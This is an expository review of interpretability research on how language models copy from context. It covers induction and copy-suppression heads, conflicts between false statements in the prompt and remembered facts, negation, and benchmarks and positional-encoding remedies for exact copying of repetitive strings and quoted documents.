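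The researchers gave similar sentences to 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 families. Most models above about 400 million parameters ranked the repeated item first after the structured sentence and avoided it after the control. In the controls, the smallest Pythia model instead repeated the most recent noun. In Llama-2-7B, induction heads attended strongly to the second "France" in the structured sentence, but not in the control.

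Activation patching showed that models distinguish two mentions of the same place. One text said that Maria would go to "France or Spain for physics, or Germany or France for math", and a second sentence repeated the places without the subjects. In that second sentence, the representation of each "France" carried information about the subject paired with it. When Boguraev and colleagues inserted one of these representations into a later, ambiguous "France", the model became more likely to continue with the matching subject.

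Induction heads offer a simpler explanation for much of this behaviour than the idea that models recognise when a repeated item adds information. The structured sentence about Lucas contains "Italy or France", so an induction head that matches "Italy or" will promote "France" in the summary. The control contains no such phrase. When the researchers reversed this pair to "France or Italy", the induction heads attended much less to "France", and models repeated it less often. Any departure from the original order hurt larger models more than smaller ones. People showed no significant effect of order, with 62.1% repeating the item when the last pair matched and 58.2% when it did not. Boguraev and colleagues caution that noise in the responses may have hidden an effect.

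## Intervention studies of false statements in the prompt: copying against remembered facts

When a model continues a list of cities, it recalls new items from memory and uses the context to avoid repeats. When a prompt states a falsehood, the answer in the context conflicts with the one the model remembers. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied this conflict with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the first sentence or recall "Apple" from training.

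### Which answer is right

"Google" is a reasonable prediction of the next word, because a writer who repeats the start of a sentence will probably end it the same way, especially after the word "Redefine".

Whether a user wants the model to follow the prompt or the facts it learned in training depends on why the prompt contradicts those facts. Someone writing a story in which Google developed the iPhone wants the model to keep to that premise, and someone who asks for an exact copy of a false sentence wants the error left in. Someone who supplies a company report newer than the training data wants the model to follow the report where the two conflict. But someone who repeats a rumour that Google developed the iPhone and asks who really did wants the answer "Apple".

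Ortu and colleagues count a higher share of factual answers as an improvement in one experiment, but describe the true answer as the model's mistake in another. In the second experiment, they sorted prompts by how similar the true and false answers were, and found that models gave the true answer more often when the two were alike. GPT-2 and Pythia were not trained to follow instructions, so whether they "should" copy can only be a question about prediction.

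### How often models copy the falsehood

Ortu and colleagues drew 10,000 prompts for each model from CounterFact, a collection of true statements paired with false alternatives. They kept only facts that the model completed correctly without a false statement in the prompt, so failure to learn the fact can't explain a wrong answer. When the prompt included the false statement, GPT-2 Small favoured the true answer in only 4% of cases, and Pythia-6.9B in 30%.

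Later work also finds that copying is common. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of the five models tested followed the prompt at least 94% of the time when it contained a single source and nothing reminded them of the competing fact. The paper also cites an earlier finding that models followed fluent false passages in 96% of cases, and suggests that clumsily swapping one name for another makes a passage look implausible. Context can also displace a remembered fact without offering any answer to copy. In another study the paper cites, models abandoned the answer they had learned in more than 60% of cases when an unrelated text came first.

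### The heads on each side

Using the logit lens, Ortu and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small's early layers, the position of "iPhone" holds information that favours "Apple", while the position of "Google" holds information that favours "Google". Later attention layers carry this information to the last position, where the false answer's logit begins to exceed the true answer's after the fifth layer. Attention layers contribute more to this difference than MLP layers do.

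To compare individual heads, the researchers calculated

Δ = (logit added to the false answer) − (logit added to the true answer).

The four heads with especially large positive values were L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10. The first three are the name-moving heads that copy "John" in sentences with a repeated name. L10H7 and L11H10, GPT-2 Small's two negative heads, had the strongest negative values and supplied 33% and 37% of the network's total negative contribution.

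L10H7 and L11H10 attend mainly to "Google", as the copying heads do, rather than attending to "iPhone" and retrieving "Apple". They favour the fact only by lowering the false answer's logit. On average they add −1.13 and −1.05 to it, the lowest values of any heads in the model, while their contributions to the true answer's logit are below the average for their layers. Ortu and colleagues suggest that lowering the logit of a word in the prompt is easier to learn than raising the logit of a word the head would have to retrieve.

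Ablating both heads reduced the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Most of GPT-2's few factual answers therefore depend on these heads, although the copying heads usually have a stronger effect on the answer in normal operation. The two heads' attention to the false word seems to account for the whole effect. When *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, a 2025 re-examination, set only that attention to zero, 65 out of 10,000 answers were factual, which is also 0.65%.

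Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention from the last position to the false word by 5, in the two negative heads of GPT-2 and in three heads of Pythia-6.9B. The share of factual answers rose to about 50% in both models. They chose 5 because it gave the most factual answers of the four multipliers they tried.

### Do the heads oppose falsehoods or copies?

The heads might suppress words that the model treats as false, or they might suppress any word that the model is about to copy. These results fit both explanations because the copied word is always false in Ortu and colleagues' prompts.

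*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* tests whether the heads oppose falsehoods or copying by putting the true answer in the first sentence, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by", so that memory and context agree. Strengthening the heads should make the model less likely to answer "Apple" if they oppose copying, but should do little harm if they oppose only falsehoods.

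Multiplying the heads' attention made both models less likely to give the true answer. In GPT-2, the share of factual answers dropped below 90% at a multiplier of 5 and below 70% at 10. In Pythia-6.9B, it also dropped below 70% at 10, and most of the other answers were "the" or "also". Strengthening random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 by these amounts had little effect on its answers to the original false prompts, so the choice of heads matters.

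At a multiplier of 5, GPT-2 stopped copying about half of the false answers but only a little over a tenth of the true ones. Equal suppression of true and false answers could produce this gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that the intervention is partly selective. Suppose "Google" leads "Apple" by 3 logits after the false sentence, while "Apple" leads its nearest rival by 8 after the true one because the model also remembers that answer. Lowering the copied word's logit by 5 would then change the answer only after the false sentence.

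The experiment shows less about what the heads do at their normal strength. They must attend to true answers to some extent, since multiplying a weight near zero would change almost nothing, but they might still attend less to true answers than to false ones. A better test would leave the heads unchanged and compare their attention to true and false words that earlier layers predict equally strongly.

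GPT-2 has stored the fact that Apple developed the iPhone, because it completes the sentence correctly when the false premise is absent. But suppressing "Google" doesn't require that fact. A head like L10H7 searches the context for whatever word the model is about to predict, so it would oppose "Google" in one prompt and "Apple" in the other without any information about which is true. The simpler explanation is that the heads weaken the copy, and the correct answer becomes the top prediction when it is the next strongest candidate.

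### Copying under another name

The next strongest candidate may also come from the prompt. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer, as "Apple Watch" contains "Apple". *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* reports that GPT-2 gave the true answer for 71% of these prompts and 23% of the others when the heads' attention was multiplied by 10. For 45% of the prompts without the true answer in the subject's name, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one.

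The rise to 50% therefore overstates GPT-2's factual recall, because many of its "factual" answers could be copies of a different word. Fewer of Pythia-6.9B's prompts contained hints (29%), and the gap between prompts with and without hints was smaller. Without a hint, its share of factual answers rose from about 30% to about 40%, so counteracting the copying through these heads seems to improve the larger model's recall modestly.

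The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. The researchers used three sentence patterns: a plain one ("iPhone was developed by Google"), one that begins with "Consider" ("Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google"), and one that begins with "Many people know". The table gives the share of factual answers in GPT-2 for some of the combinations.

| False sentence | Sentence to complete | Unaltered model | Attention × 5 | Attention × 10 |
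|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 4.1% | 50.3% | 52.7% |
| "Consider" | "Consider" | 0.5% | 29.0% | 44.8% |
| "Many people know" | "Many people know" | 0.1% | 29.9% | 33.0% |
| "Consider" | Plain | 21.9% | 76.5% | 54.3% |
| "Many people know" | Plain | 19.3% | 69.9% | 38.2% |

For each way of wording the second sentence, GPT-2 gave the fewest factual answers when the first sentence had the same form. Induction can explain this, because an induction head has a longer match when the sentences share their wording. The truth of the first sentence can't explain the differences, since it is equally false in every row. Replacing "Redefine" with phrases such as "This is true" had less effect. The same GPT-2 heads still favored the copied answer and the same ones still favored the factual answer, with some variation in strength.

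### Heads that change sides

Labels such as "factual head" also do not always hold across subjects. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, each of GPT-2's main heads consistently favoured either the true or the false answer, though the size of its contribution varied with the type of answer. In Pythia-6.9B, head L24H5 favoured the false answer when the answer was a location and the true answer when it was a language. Its average Δ over all prompts was 0.03, so a search based on averages would have missed it. The researchers suspect that heads specialise more in larger models, but they compared only two models, from different families, and say that a proper test needs several sizes from one family.

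The degree of conflict can also matter. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes 2025 work by Li and colleagues in which heads that promoted the context and heads that promoted memory could switch roles when the conflict changed slightly. Altering one head may therefore not reliably steer a model towards either source, and the effects of altering several may not add up.

### A direction between copying and recall

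Researchers can also change the residual stream directly instead of picking out heads. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) looked for a direction that would move a model from copying to recall or back. They used three instruction-tuned models: Gemma2-2B, OLMo-2-1B and T5Gemma-2B, which has separate parts for reading the prompt and writing the answer.

To find the direction, they wrote pairs of sentences containing the same false answer. For a question about which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (it is in Antarctica), one sentence placed the ridge in the Americas "according to records". The other mentioned the Americas as a source of seeds for gardeners. The researchers averaged the activations for each kind of sentence and subtracted:

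v = μ_irrelevant − μ_relevant.

They then replaced an activation h with h + αv at a chosen layer and position. A positive α should make a relevant passage resemble an irrelevant one and so favour recall, while a negative α should favour copying. The relevant and irrelevant passages both contain a false answer, so the direction v can't simply separate truth from falsehood. It is better understood as a signal of whether the passage answers the question.

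The two changes required very different interventions:

| | From recall to copying | From copying to recall |
|---|---|---|
| Strength that worked best | α = −3 | α = +30 |
| Where it worked | The subject, the false answer or the last token | Only the false answer |
| Effect on fluency | Small | Sharp rises in perplexity |
| Most effective layers | Middle to late | Early to middle |

When Farahani and colleagues intervened at the false answer in Gemma2-2B, later layers attended less to that answer and more to the subject of the question, and the model's prediction moved to the remembered fact. They call this "jamming". Changes in the MLP layers were slight. Intervening at the subject or the last token could reduce copying without restoring the remembered answer. They argue that by the last token, the model is already set to answer from the passage.

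Copying is "easier to induce" than recall in that it takes a weaker intervention and does less damage, but its reported success rates are lower. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the best intervention raised the share of remembered answers from near zero to 66% in Gemma2-2B, about 74% in T5Gemma-2B and 25% in OLMo-2-1B. The paper reports peaks of 34%, 46% and 15% for induced copying in the same models, but elsewhere it presents similar figures as the rate of recall before the intervention.

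Some of the asymmetry may come from the set-up. The models were told to copy an answer from the passage if it contained one and otherwise to use their own knowledge, so pushing them towards recall went against the instruction. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction may have shaped the boundary they measured. The tests of recall also used passages with authoritative statements, while the tests of copying used vague ones. OLMo's weaker results could be due to its smaller size, as the paper suggests, or to its different model family.

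### When context prevents recall

Opposing a copied word late in the model can restore a fact only if the model has retrieved it. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) reports that this retrieval can fail much earlier. Normally, MLP layers at the position of a named person or thing add information about it, including facts the model has learned. When the prompt contains a conflicting passage, early attention to that passage suppresses this contribution. The suppression is much weaker when the person or thing is shown in an image and not named in the text, even though the MLP contribution without a conflict is about as strong for images as for names.

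The model can therefore give the copied answer because it never fully recalls the alternative. If something similar happens in GPT-2, it could help explain why opposing the false answer in late layers so often produced neither answer. But the experiments used different models and prompts, and nobody has tested this link.

### Suppressing an answer after "not"

A negated question rules out one answer without supplying another. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* compares questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be an acceptable answer to the second. Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of originally correct answers stayed the same when the question was negated. Among recent commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated about 52% of its answers and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%.

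In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, five attention heads help make the original answer less likely. They can be suppressing a copy only if that answer is in the prompt. In the factual questions, it isn't. The prompt contains "Spain", but the model has to recall "Madrid". The researchers averaged their results over six benchmarks, two of which add documents that may contain the answer and two of which add images. The heads' effect is therefore only weak evidence about copy suppression.

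The mechanism also seems to differ from that of L10H7. One of the five Gemma heads normally attends to words such as "Spain" and supports the original answer. In successful cases, negation cut its attention to these words from 36.3% to 8.6%, so it retrieved less of the answer. Restoring only what this head reads from those words undid 0.8% of the shift in preference between the two answers, compared with 21.4% for restoring the full outputs of all five heads. The reduced retrieval therefore can't be the main cause of the shift. Restoring 256 selected MLP neurons undid 24.7%, and restoring them together with the five heads undid 35.2%.

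When the model wrongly repeated its answer, the same head's attention fell only to 17.2%. The researchers conclude that the correction still occurs in these failures but is too weak. Models repeated answers more often when they had been more confident of them. If a model used its knowledge of the capital to decide which city to exclude, greater confidence should have made repetition less likely.

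*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) instead attributes failures in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to attention heads in late layers that promote the answer that would be right without the negation. Disabling late attention greatly improves accuracy. The paper finds that the models handle negation partly by suppressing the original concept, but more by building a representation of its opposite in the middle layers. The two explanations are compatible, since a weak correction and strong late support for the old answer would both lead to repetition.

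### Wrong answers in worked examples

Incorrect worked examples in a prompt can also mislead a model. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models worked examples with correct or incorrect answers, then read out predictions from intermediate layers. Early layers behaved similarly in both cases, but when the examples were wrong, accuracy fell steadily after a critical layer. The researchers called this effect overthinking and traced it partly to "false induction heads", late heads that attend to the wrong answers in earlier examples and copy them. Ablating these heads reduced the effect.

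A correct answer in the middle layers may be an intermediate result on the way to the answer the examples call for, although the term "overthinking" implies that the model should give the earlier answer. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies off-by-one addition, in which every example gives a sum that is one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Models first work out the ordinary sum, then apply the change they have inferred from the examples. The paper argues that false examples prompt a similar two-step process, and identifies two further groups of heads involved in it. If a user has changed the labels on purpose, removing the heads that copy them could make the model more truthful but less likely to do what the user wants.

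## Tests of exact copying on request, including quotation

When a user asks for a quotation, the model has to reproduce the source token for token, including any errors. It also has to stop where the requested passage ends. If the source continues past that point, the model has to suppress copying the next word, so even exact copying can require some suppression.

### Faulty sentences and broken patterns

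*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as their training compute grows. Two of the 11 winning tasks test copying, one by requiring the model to copy and the other by requiring it to suppress copying.

The Resisting Correction test has 7,344 prompts with instructions to repeat the input. Each prompt gives a few examples of correct copying and then a sentence with something unusual in it, such as "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." The prompt ends partway through the copy, just before the misspelled word, and the test compares the probabilities the model assigns to "prios" and "priors". Other prompts change a word in a famous quotation or turn a singular into a plural. Small models usually repeated the sentence unchanged, while larger ones corrected it more often.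 GPT-4 fixed the spelling in one example.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models have stronger expectations about which sentences are likely, and that these expectations override the prompt. The prompts are imperfect evidence for this because their example sentences contain no mistakes, so they fit "write the sentence correctly" as well as "copy the sentence". Only the instruction distinguishes the two tasks, and most of the tested models had no training in following instructions. Human annotators still agreed with the intended answer on every prompt they checked.

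In the other task, Pattern Match Suppression, the model must continue a text in a way that breaks a repetitive pattern. For example, the instruction might be to write a sequence that alternates between A and B but ends unexpectedly. After "A, B, A, B, A," the right answer is another A. An induction head would promote B, which has followed every earlier A, so the model has to suppress the copy to follow the instruction. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the failures to models being distracted by the easier task of continuing the pattern from the harder one in the instruction.

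Larger models therefore copied too little in one task and too much in the other. Strengthening or weakening copying in general would improve performance on one task and worsen it on the other. To do both tasks well, a model must use the instruction to determine how much to copy.

Performance on several of the winning tasks fell as models got larger and then rose again in the largest of Google's PaLM models, so the downward trends can't be used to predict how later models will perform.

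### Strings that repeat themselves

Much newer models still make mistakes when copying text that contains nothing to correct, if the text is repetitive enough. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus in June 2026. The models had to copy strings made of two symbols and rewrite a comma-separated list of measurements as a Python list. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 on strings of lowercase letters. Both groups counted a copy as correct only if all of it matched.

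| Text to copy | Lengths | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Two symbols in a nested, repetitive order | 128 to 4,095 symbols | 50 in each of five length ranges |
| Two symbols, one of them 95% of the time | 128 to 4,095 symbols | 50 in each of five length ranges |
| Measurements that repeat every 2 to 10 values | 200, 300, 400 and 500 values | 50 per length |
| Random letters | 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 letters | 50 per length |
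| Blocks of one letter, about 100 letters long on average | The same | 50 per length |
| One letter throughout | The same | 50 per length |

All five models failed on a substantial share of the symbol and measurement inputs. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%, although every input fitted easily into the models' context windows.

Models that copied random letters almost perfectly sometimes failed badly on long runs of one letter. Some copies ran far past the end of the string and others stopped early. Qwen3.5 made both errors on strings of 300 identical letters, and it returned nothing for one such string. In 250 trials of each kind of string, it gave empty answers for 69 strings of a single letter (28%), 43 strings of blocks (17%) and no strings of random letters.

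These models can often write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Most of the tests turned this off or kept it low, so the scores mostly measure copying with little or no written reasoning. Wen and colleagues disabled it for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for Gemini. Guo and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5 and Gemini at a medium setting.

Length alone cannot explain the failures. Wen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus on sequences of 1,000 symbols, varying only the amount of repetition. They repeated a random block of 4 to 10 symbols, then flipped each symbol with probability p. A block of m symbols survives intact with probability (1 − p)^m, so with blocks of four, a flip rate of 2% leaves 92% of the blocks intact and a rate of 20% leaves 41%. All three models copied less accurately when more blocks were intact.

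Two kinds of error could explain that result. A model might lose its place among identical blocks, or it might continue the regular pattern where the source departs from it, much as larger models corrected "prios". At a flip rate of 2%, a string has only about 20 irregular symbols, but each interrupts a pattern the model has seen many times.

### Why matching the preceding tokens fails

A model that copies by induction finds its place in the source by matching the last few tokens it has written. This works well for random letters. There are 26³ = 17,576 possible three-letter sequences, so in a random string of 300 letters, any particular sequence has less than a 2% chance of appearing again. Guo and colleagues cite a proof by Jelassi and colleagues that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings this way, provided no sequence of a certain length occurs twice.

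The nested strings are designed to violate that condition. Wen and colleagues start with one symbol, then repeatedly write out the string so far, a random symbol, and the string again. Three rounds might turn 0 into 010, then 0100010, then 010001010100010. In the last string, "010" occurs five times, followed by 0, 1, 1, 0 and the end of the string. A model that has just written "010" and matches only on those three symbols cannot tell which continuation is correct.

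A model that copies by matching its last two letters against the source cannot determine when to stop if every letter is the same. Suppose the source is "bbbbb" followed by an end marker. It contains four pairs of adjacent b's, three followed by another b and one by the end marker. The model finds the same four matches whether it has written two letters, four or five. If it always picks the most common continuation, it will write b forever. If it samples in proportion to the matches, it has a one-in-four chance of stopping at every step, regardless of how much remains to be copied.

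For 300 b's, there are 299 pairs, and only one comes before the end marker. The probability that sampling stops at exactly the right length is

(298/299)^298 × (1/299) ≈ 0.0012,

or about once in 800 attempts. This leaves out matches within the copy itself, which would all favour another b.

Matching on more letters solves the problem only if the match reaches back to the beginning of the string, which amounts to counting the letters. Tokens that span several letters reduce the count but don't remove the ambiguity. For example, one OpenAI tokenizer splits 300 b's into 75 identical tokens of four letters each.

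Alternatively, a model can copy by position, fetching the 40th source token when the 40th output token is due. This is difficult because the distance between the two tokens depends on the length of the source. If the prompt has a fixed number of tokens between the source and the copy, the distance is the source length plus a constant. An attention head that has learned to look back 102 tokens for a 100-token source would need to look back 502 for a 500-token source.

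Most current models encode positions with rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. How well a query matches a key then depends on the distance between their tokens, which suits attending to tokens a fixed distance away. Wen and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer with this type of encoding can copy every string made from a two-symbol alphabet, even if the strings are at most five symbols long. Two layers with RoPE are enough in principle, so the architecture of larger models doesn't rule out copying by position.

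Training seems to lead to a mixture of the two methods. When Wen and colleagues trained small transformers on uniformly random strings of up to 100 symbols, the models copied such strings perfectly but did poorly on unbalanced ones, as one would expect from matching. Training on unbalanced strings fixed this, but only up to the lengths used in training. One of the trained models attended partly to the markers around the source, which could help it work out positions, and partly in the pattern typical of induction. In a failed copy, the last layer attended to the right symbol but also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby. Wen and colleagues infer that commercial models use a similar mixture, which would explain why both length and repetition cause errors. They did not look inside those models.

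Guo and colleagues show how limited numerical precision can also make a model lose count. To compute an average over earlier tokens, attention adds up many small terms. If a computer keeps adding the same rounded number to a total, the total eventually becomes so large that adding the number no longer changes it. From then on, another b doesn't change the model's logits, so a model that correctly writes the last b must keep writing b's. The proof holds for models of any width, but only if they have no positional encoding or encode position as an attention bias that levels off with distance. It doesn't apply to RoPE, so rounding is a possible but unproven cause of overruns in GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5.

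### Encodings that keep the model's place

Both groups propose ways to make copying by position easier. Wen and colleagues give each token a row and a column instead of a single position, starting a new row at every line break. If the source is on one line and the copy on the next, matching tokens are the same number of columns apart, often zero, whatever the length of the string.

They pretrained otherwise identical models with standard RoPE and with the two-dimensional version, then fine-tuned both on unbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of strings that the models with 1.4 billion parameters copied exactly.

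| Test strings | Encoding | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced, as in fine-tuning | Standard | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unbalanced, as in fine-tuning | Two-dimensional | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |
| Nested | Standard | 21.6 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nested | Two-dimensional | 100.0 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 87.3 |

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a much larger model with ordinary RoPE, on the same strings, and it still failed. This comparison is more informative than the one between the fine-tuned models and commercial ones, which had no special training for the task.

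The new encoding had little effect on other measures of performance. The 1.4-billion-parameter model averaged 46.8% on common-sense questions, compared with 45.9% for the standard one. In a separate comparison of 730-million-parameter models, the loss on held-out web text was 2.388 with the new encoding and 2.381 without it. But the method depends on line breaks, so it offers almost no advantage in text without them. A variant that learns where rows begin kept working when the researchers replaced the line break with another symbol, but they haven't tried it in large-scale pretraining.

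Guo and colleagues instead encode each token's position in the information that attention retrieves. At each token, heads in the first layer attend to the marker at the start of the source or of the copy, and rotate the retrieved vector by an angle that depends on the distance to that marker. Each head's rotation repeats after a different prime number of tokens, which in their experiments were 5, 7, 11 and 13. For a token 300 places from its marker, dividing the distance by these primes leaves remainders of 0, 6, 3 and 1. By the Chinese remainder theorem, no other distance below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 has the same four remainders. The second layer attends to the source token whose remainders match those of the next position in the copy. If that token is the marker at the end of the source, the copy stops.

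They trained this two-layer model and five six-layer models that handle position in more conventional ways on strings of up to 2,000 letters. Near that limit, the RoPE models copied 97% of random strings, 81% of strings made of blocks and 26% of strings of one repeated letter, though the last figure varied widely between training runs. None of the other conventional models did better on repeated letters. The two-layer model scored 100% on all three types. The conventional models failed at lengths within the training range, so their failures aren't just a problem of generalising to longer strings.

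The new model also copied at least 98% of strings correctly on average at lengths from 2,008 to 5,000 letters. At 5,008 letters, accuracy dropped to 0.35% on random strings and 25% on blocks. Positions 5,005 places apart have identical remainders, so this drop is strong evidence that the model had been using the remainders to track its position. The researchers built the prime numbers into the model and trained it only to copy, and nobody has yet shown that this encoding works in a general language model.

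### Quoting a passage from a document

Users more often want a clause from a contract or a few lines of code than a string of identical letters. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around such requests in *When Copying Is Hard*. A model must extract clauses from company filings and put them in JSON, a structured format, return a passage from a scientific article, or briefly explain a piece of Python code and then reproduce it. In a fourth task, it must reproduce a synthetic cryptographic key, which is a long string of random characters. The test sets contain 141, 145, 229 and 250 examples. A single wrong character makes an answer wrong, although the scoring ignores some differences in white space, especially in code.

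The table shows the percentage of exact answers. CopyGen is a method that Zhang and colleagues developed for controlling copying during generation.

| Model | Contracts | Articles | Code | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 33.3 | 80.0 | 65.5 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41.8 | 80.0 | 90.8 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.0 | 77.2 | 97.4 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 77.2 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
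| Qwen3-8B with CopyGen | 34.8 | 86.2 | 96.5 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 96.5 | 94.5 | 97.8 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, with CopyGen | 96.5 | 94.5 | 98.3 | 96.8 |

The first two models are small, inexpensive ones from 2025, so only DeepSeek V4 Pro's results are strong evidence about leading models in 2026. It copied nearly all the random keys but barely more than half the contract clauses, so its main difficulty with contracts can't be copying long strings of characters. The contract task also requires the model to identify where a clause begins and ends and to fit it into JSON. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B from 16% to 96% on contracts, which suggests that much of its initial failure came from answering in the wrong form.

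Zhang and colleagues describe two main types of error. In a mismatch, the model replaces a token in the middle of the passage, as when it wrote "Ipv" for "IPv" inside a key. In an overrun, it continues to copy after the passage should have ended. They compared the logit of the next source token with that of its strongest competitor:

margin = z_source − max z_other.

The margin was large and positive for most correctly copied tokens. Mismatches tended to occur where it fell slightly below zero. At overruns, where the model should have stopped copying, the margin stayed slightly above zero. The model needs slightly more copying to avoid mismatches and slightly more suppression to avoid overruns.

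CopyGen leaves the language model's weights unchanged and adds small trained components that intervene during generation:

1. It waits until at least the last five output tokens match a stretch of the source, and a trained component then decides whether to start copying.
2. Another component proposes how many of the following source tokens to copy.
3. The language model processes the proposed tokens, and a third component adds a correction of between −8 and +8 to each margin. CopyGen outputs the tokens up to the first one whose corrected margin is not above zero.

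CopyGen raised the average rate of exact matches across Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B from 51.9% to 70.3%. It also made generation about 15 times faster, because the model can check many proposed tokens in one step. Almost all of the accuracy gain comes from the correction. Without it, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.5%, compared with 60.3% for the unaltered model.

Adding 1 to every margin, a uniform push towards the source, raised Qwen3-8B's average on contracts, articles and code from 58.0% to only 59.5%, whereas the learned correction raised it to 72.9%. Small margins occur both at difficult tokens within a passage and at its end, so the size of a margin isn't enough to determine which way to correct it. The trained component also uses the model's internal state, which evidently contains some information about whether the passage is over.

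Ordinary fine-tuning helped much more than CopyGen. It raised the three models' average to 91.3%, and adding CopyGen brought it to 95.2%. CopyGen's corrections also transfer unevenly across types of text. When Zhang and colleagues trained it only on articles and code, Qwen3-8B's score on contracts stayed at 16.3%. Other remedies build copying into the model before training, which changes how the ability develops.

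### What a wrong copy leaves open

Weak copying, active suppression or losing its place in the text can each make a model copy incorrectly, and the output often looks the same in each case. Suppose a model asked to copy the misspelling "prios" writes "priors" because the logit of "priors" is 1 higher. The model's knowledge of English might favour "priors" by 4 while copying adds only 3 to "prios", or copying might add 5 and a suppressing head might take away 2. Removing the suppressing head would fix the copy only in the second case.

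Suppression could plausibly explain these failures. Removing GPT-2 Small's negative heads made it better at supplying the right name, and its entropy neurons do the most harm when a passage repeats exactly. But nobody has removed such components from the commercial models that failed these tests, and outside researchers can't run such experiments on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The form of an error can suggest its cause. If a copy of a repeating signal leaves out exactly one cycle and is otherwise perfect, the model probably lost its place. Exact-match scoring discards this information because it treats a missing cycle and a mistyped digit alike. An overrun is more ambiguous, since the model may have lost count, or it may have detected the end but given the end marker a lower logit than the repeated token. Empty answers are even less informative because they contain no copied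 tokens to show where the process went wrong.

### Separate routes for tokens and meanings

Researchers need to know which components do the copying before they can tell whether a model failed because its copying was weak. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that models copy meaningful text in two ways at once. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word. The study covers Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

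The two types are easiest to tell apart on words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which Llama-2-7B splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Feucht and colleagues wrote a series of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeated the random tokens and added only "w". In a control prompt, they replaced everything before the repeat with other random tokens, leaving nothing to copy. They took one head's output at the last random token before the final "w" in the original prompt and inserted it at the same place in the control prompt.

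At that place, the next token is "w". A head that copies only the next token should make "w" more likely there but have no effect on what follows it. If the inserted output makes "ax" more likely after "w", the head has probably carried information about the whole word. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,024 names and phrases c, each made of tokens c₁, c₂ and so on:

concept copying score = average of P(c₂ with the head's output inserted) − P(c₂ in the control).

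The token copying score uses random tokens r₁, r₂ … in place of the word and measures the change in the probability of r₁, the next token. Some heads also raised the probability of r₂, which was measured as a check, but by at most a third as much as the strongest concept heads raised that of c₂. The concept heads therefore seem to carry meaningful units and not just any two tokens in a row.

The two scores were uncorrelated, and few heads ranked near the top on both. Concept heads were concentrated in the early-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more common in late layers. When Llama-2-7B was about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attended to "window" and the concept heads to "ane", the last token, which is where earlier research had found that models gather information about a word. Some heads attended to both places.

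Feucht and colleagues then mean-ablated the highest-scoring heads of each type. The models had to copy a list of ten words or produce a transformed version of it. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, based on 1,024 prompts per task.

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
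| Capitalise English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |

Copying nonsense depends on the token heads because there is no meaning to copy, while translation depends on the concept heads because it keeps the meaning but changes the tokens. Either set of heads can copy English words, so removing one set did little harm, and a test of English copying would miss the loss. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results, but removing token heads had less clear effects in Pythia-6.9B. The contrast between translation and copying was weaker in tests that used only single-token words, perhaps because token heads can help translate them.

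A patching experiment supports the idea that concept heads carry meaning independently of language. The researchers took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child". Function vector heads encode the task instead, and inserting their outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one led the model to translate the German word into English. The same head can play both roles, since in both Llama models the head with the highest concept copying score was also the strongest function vector head.

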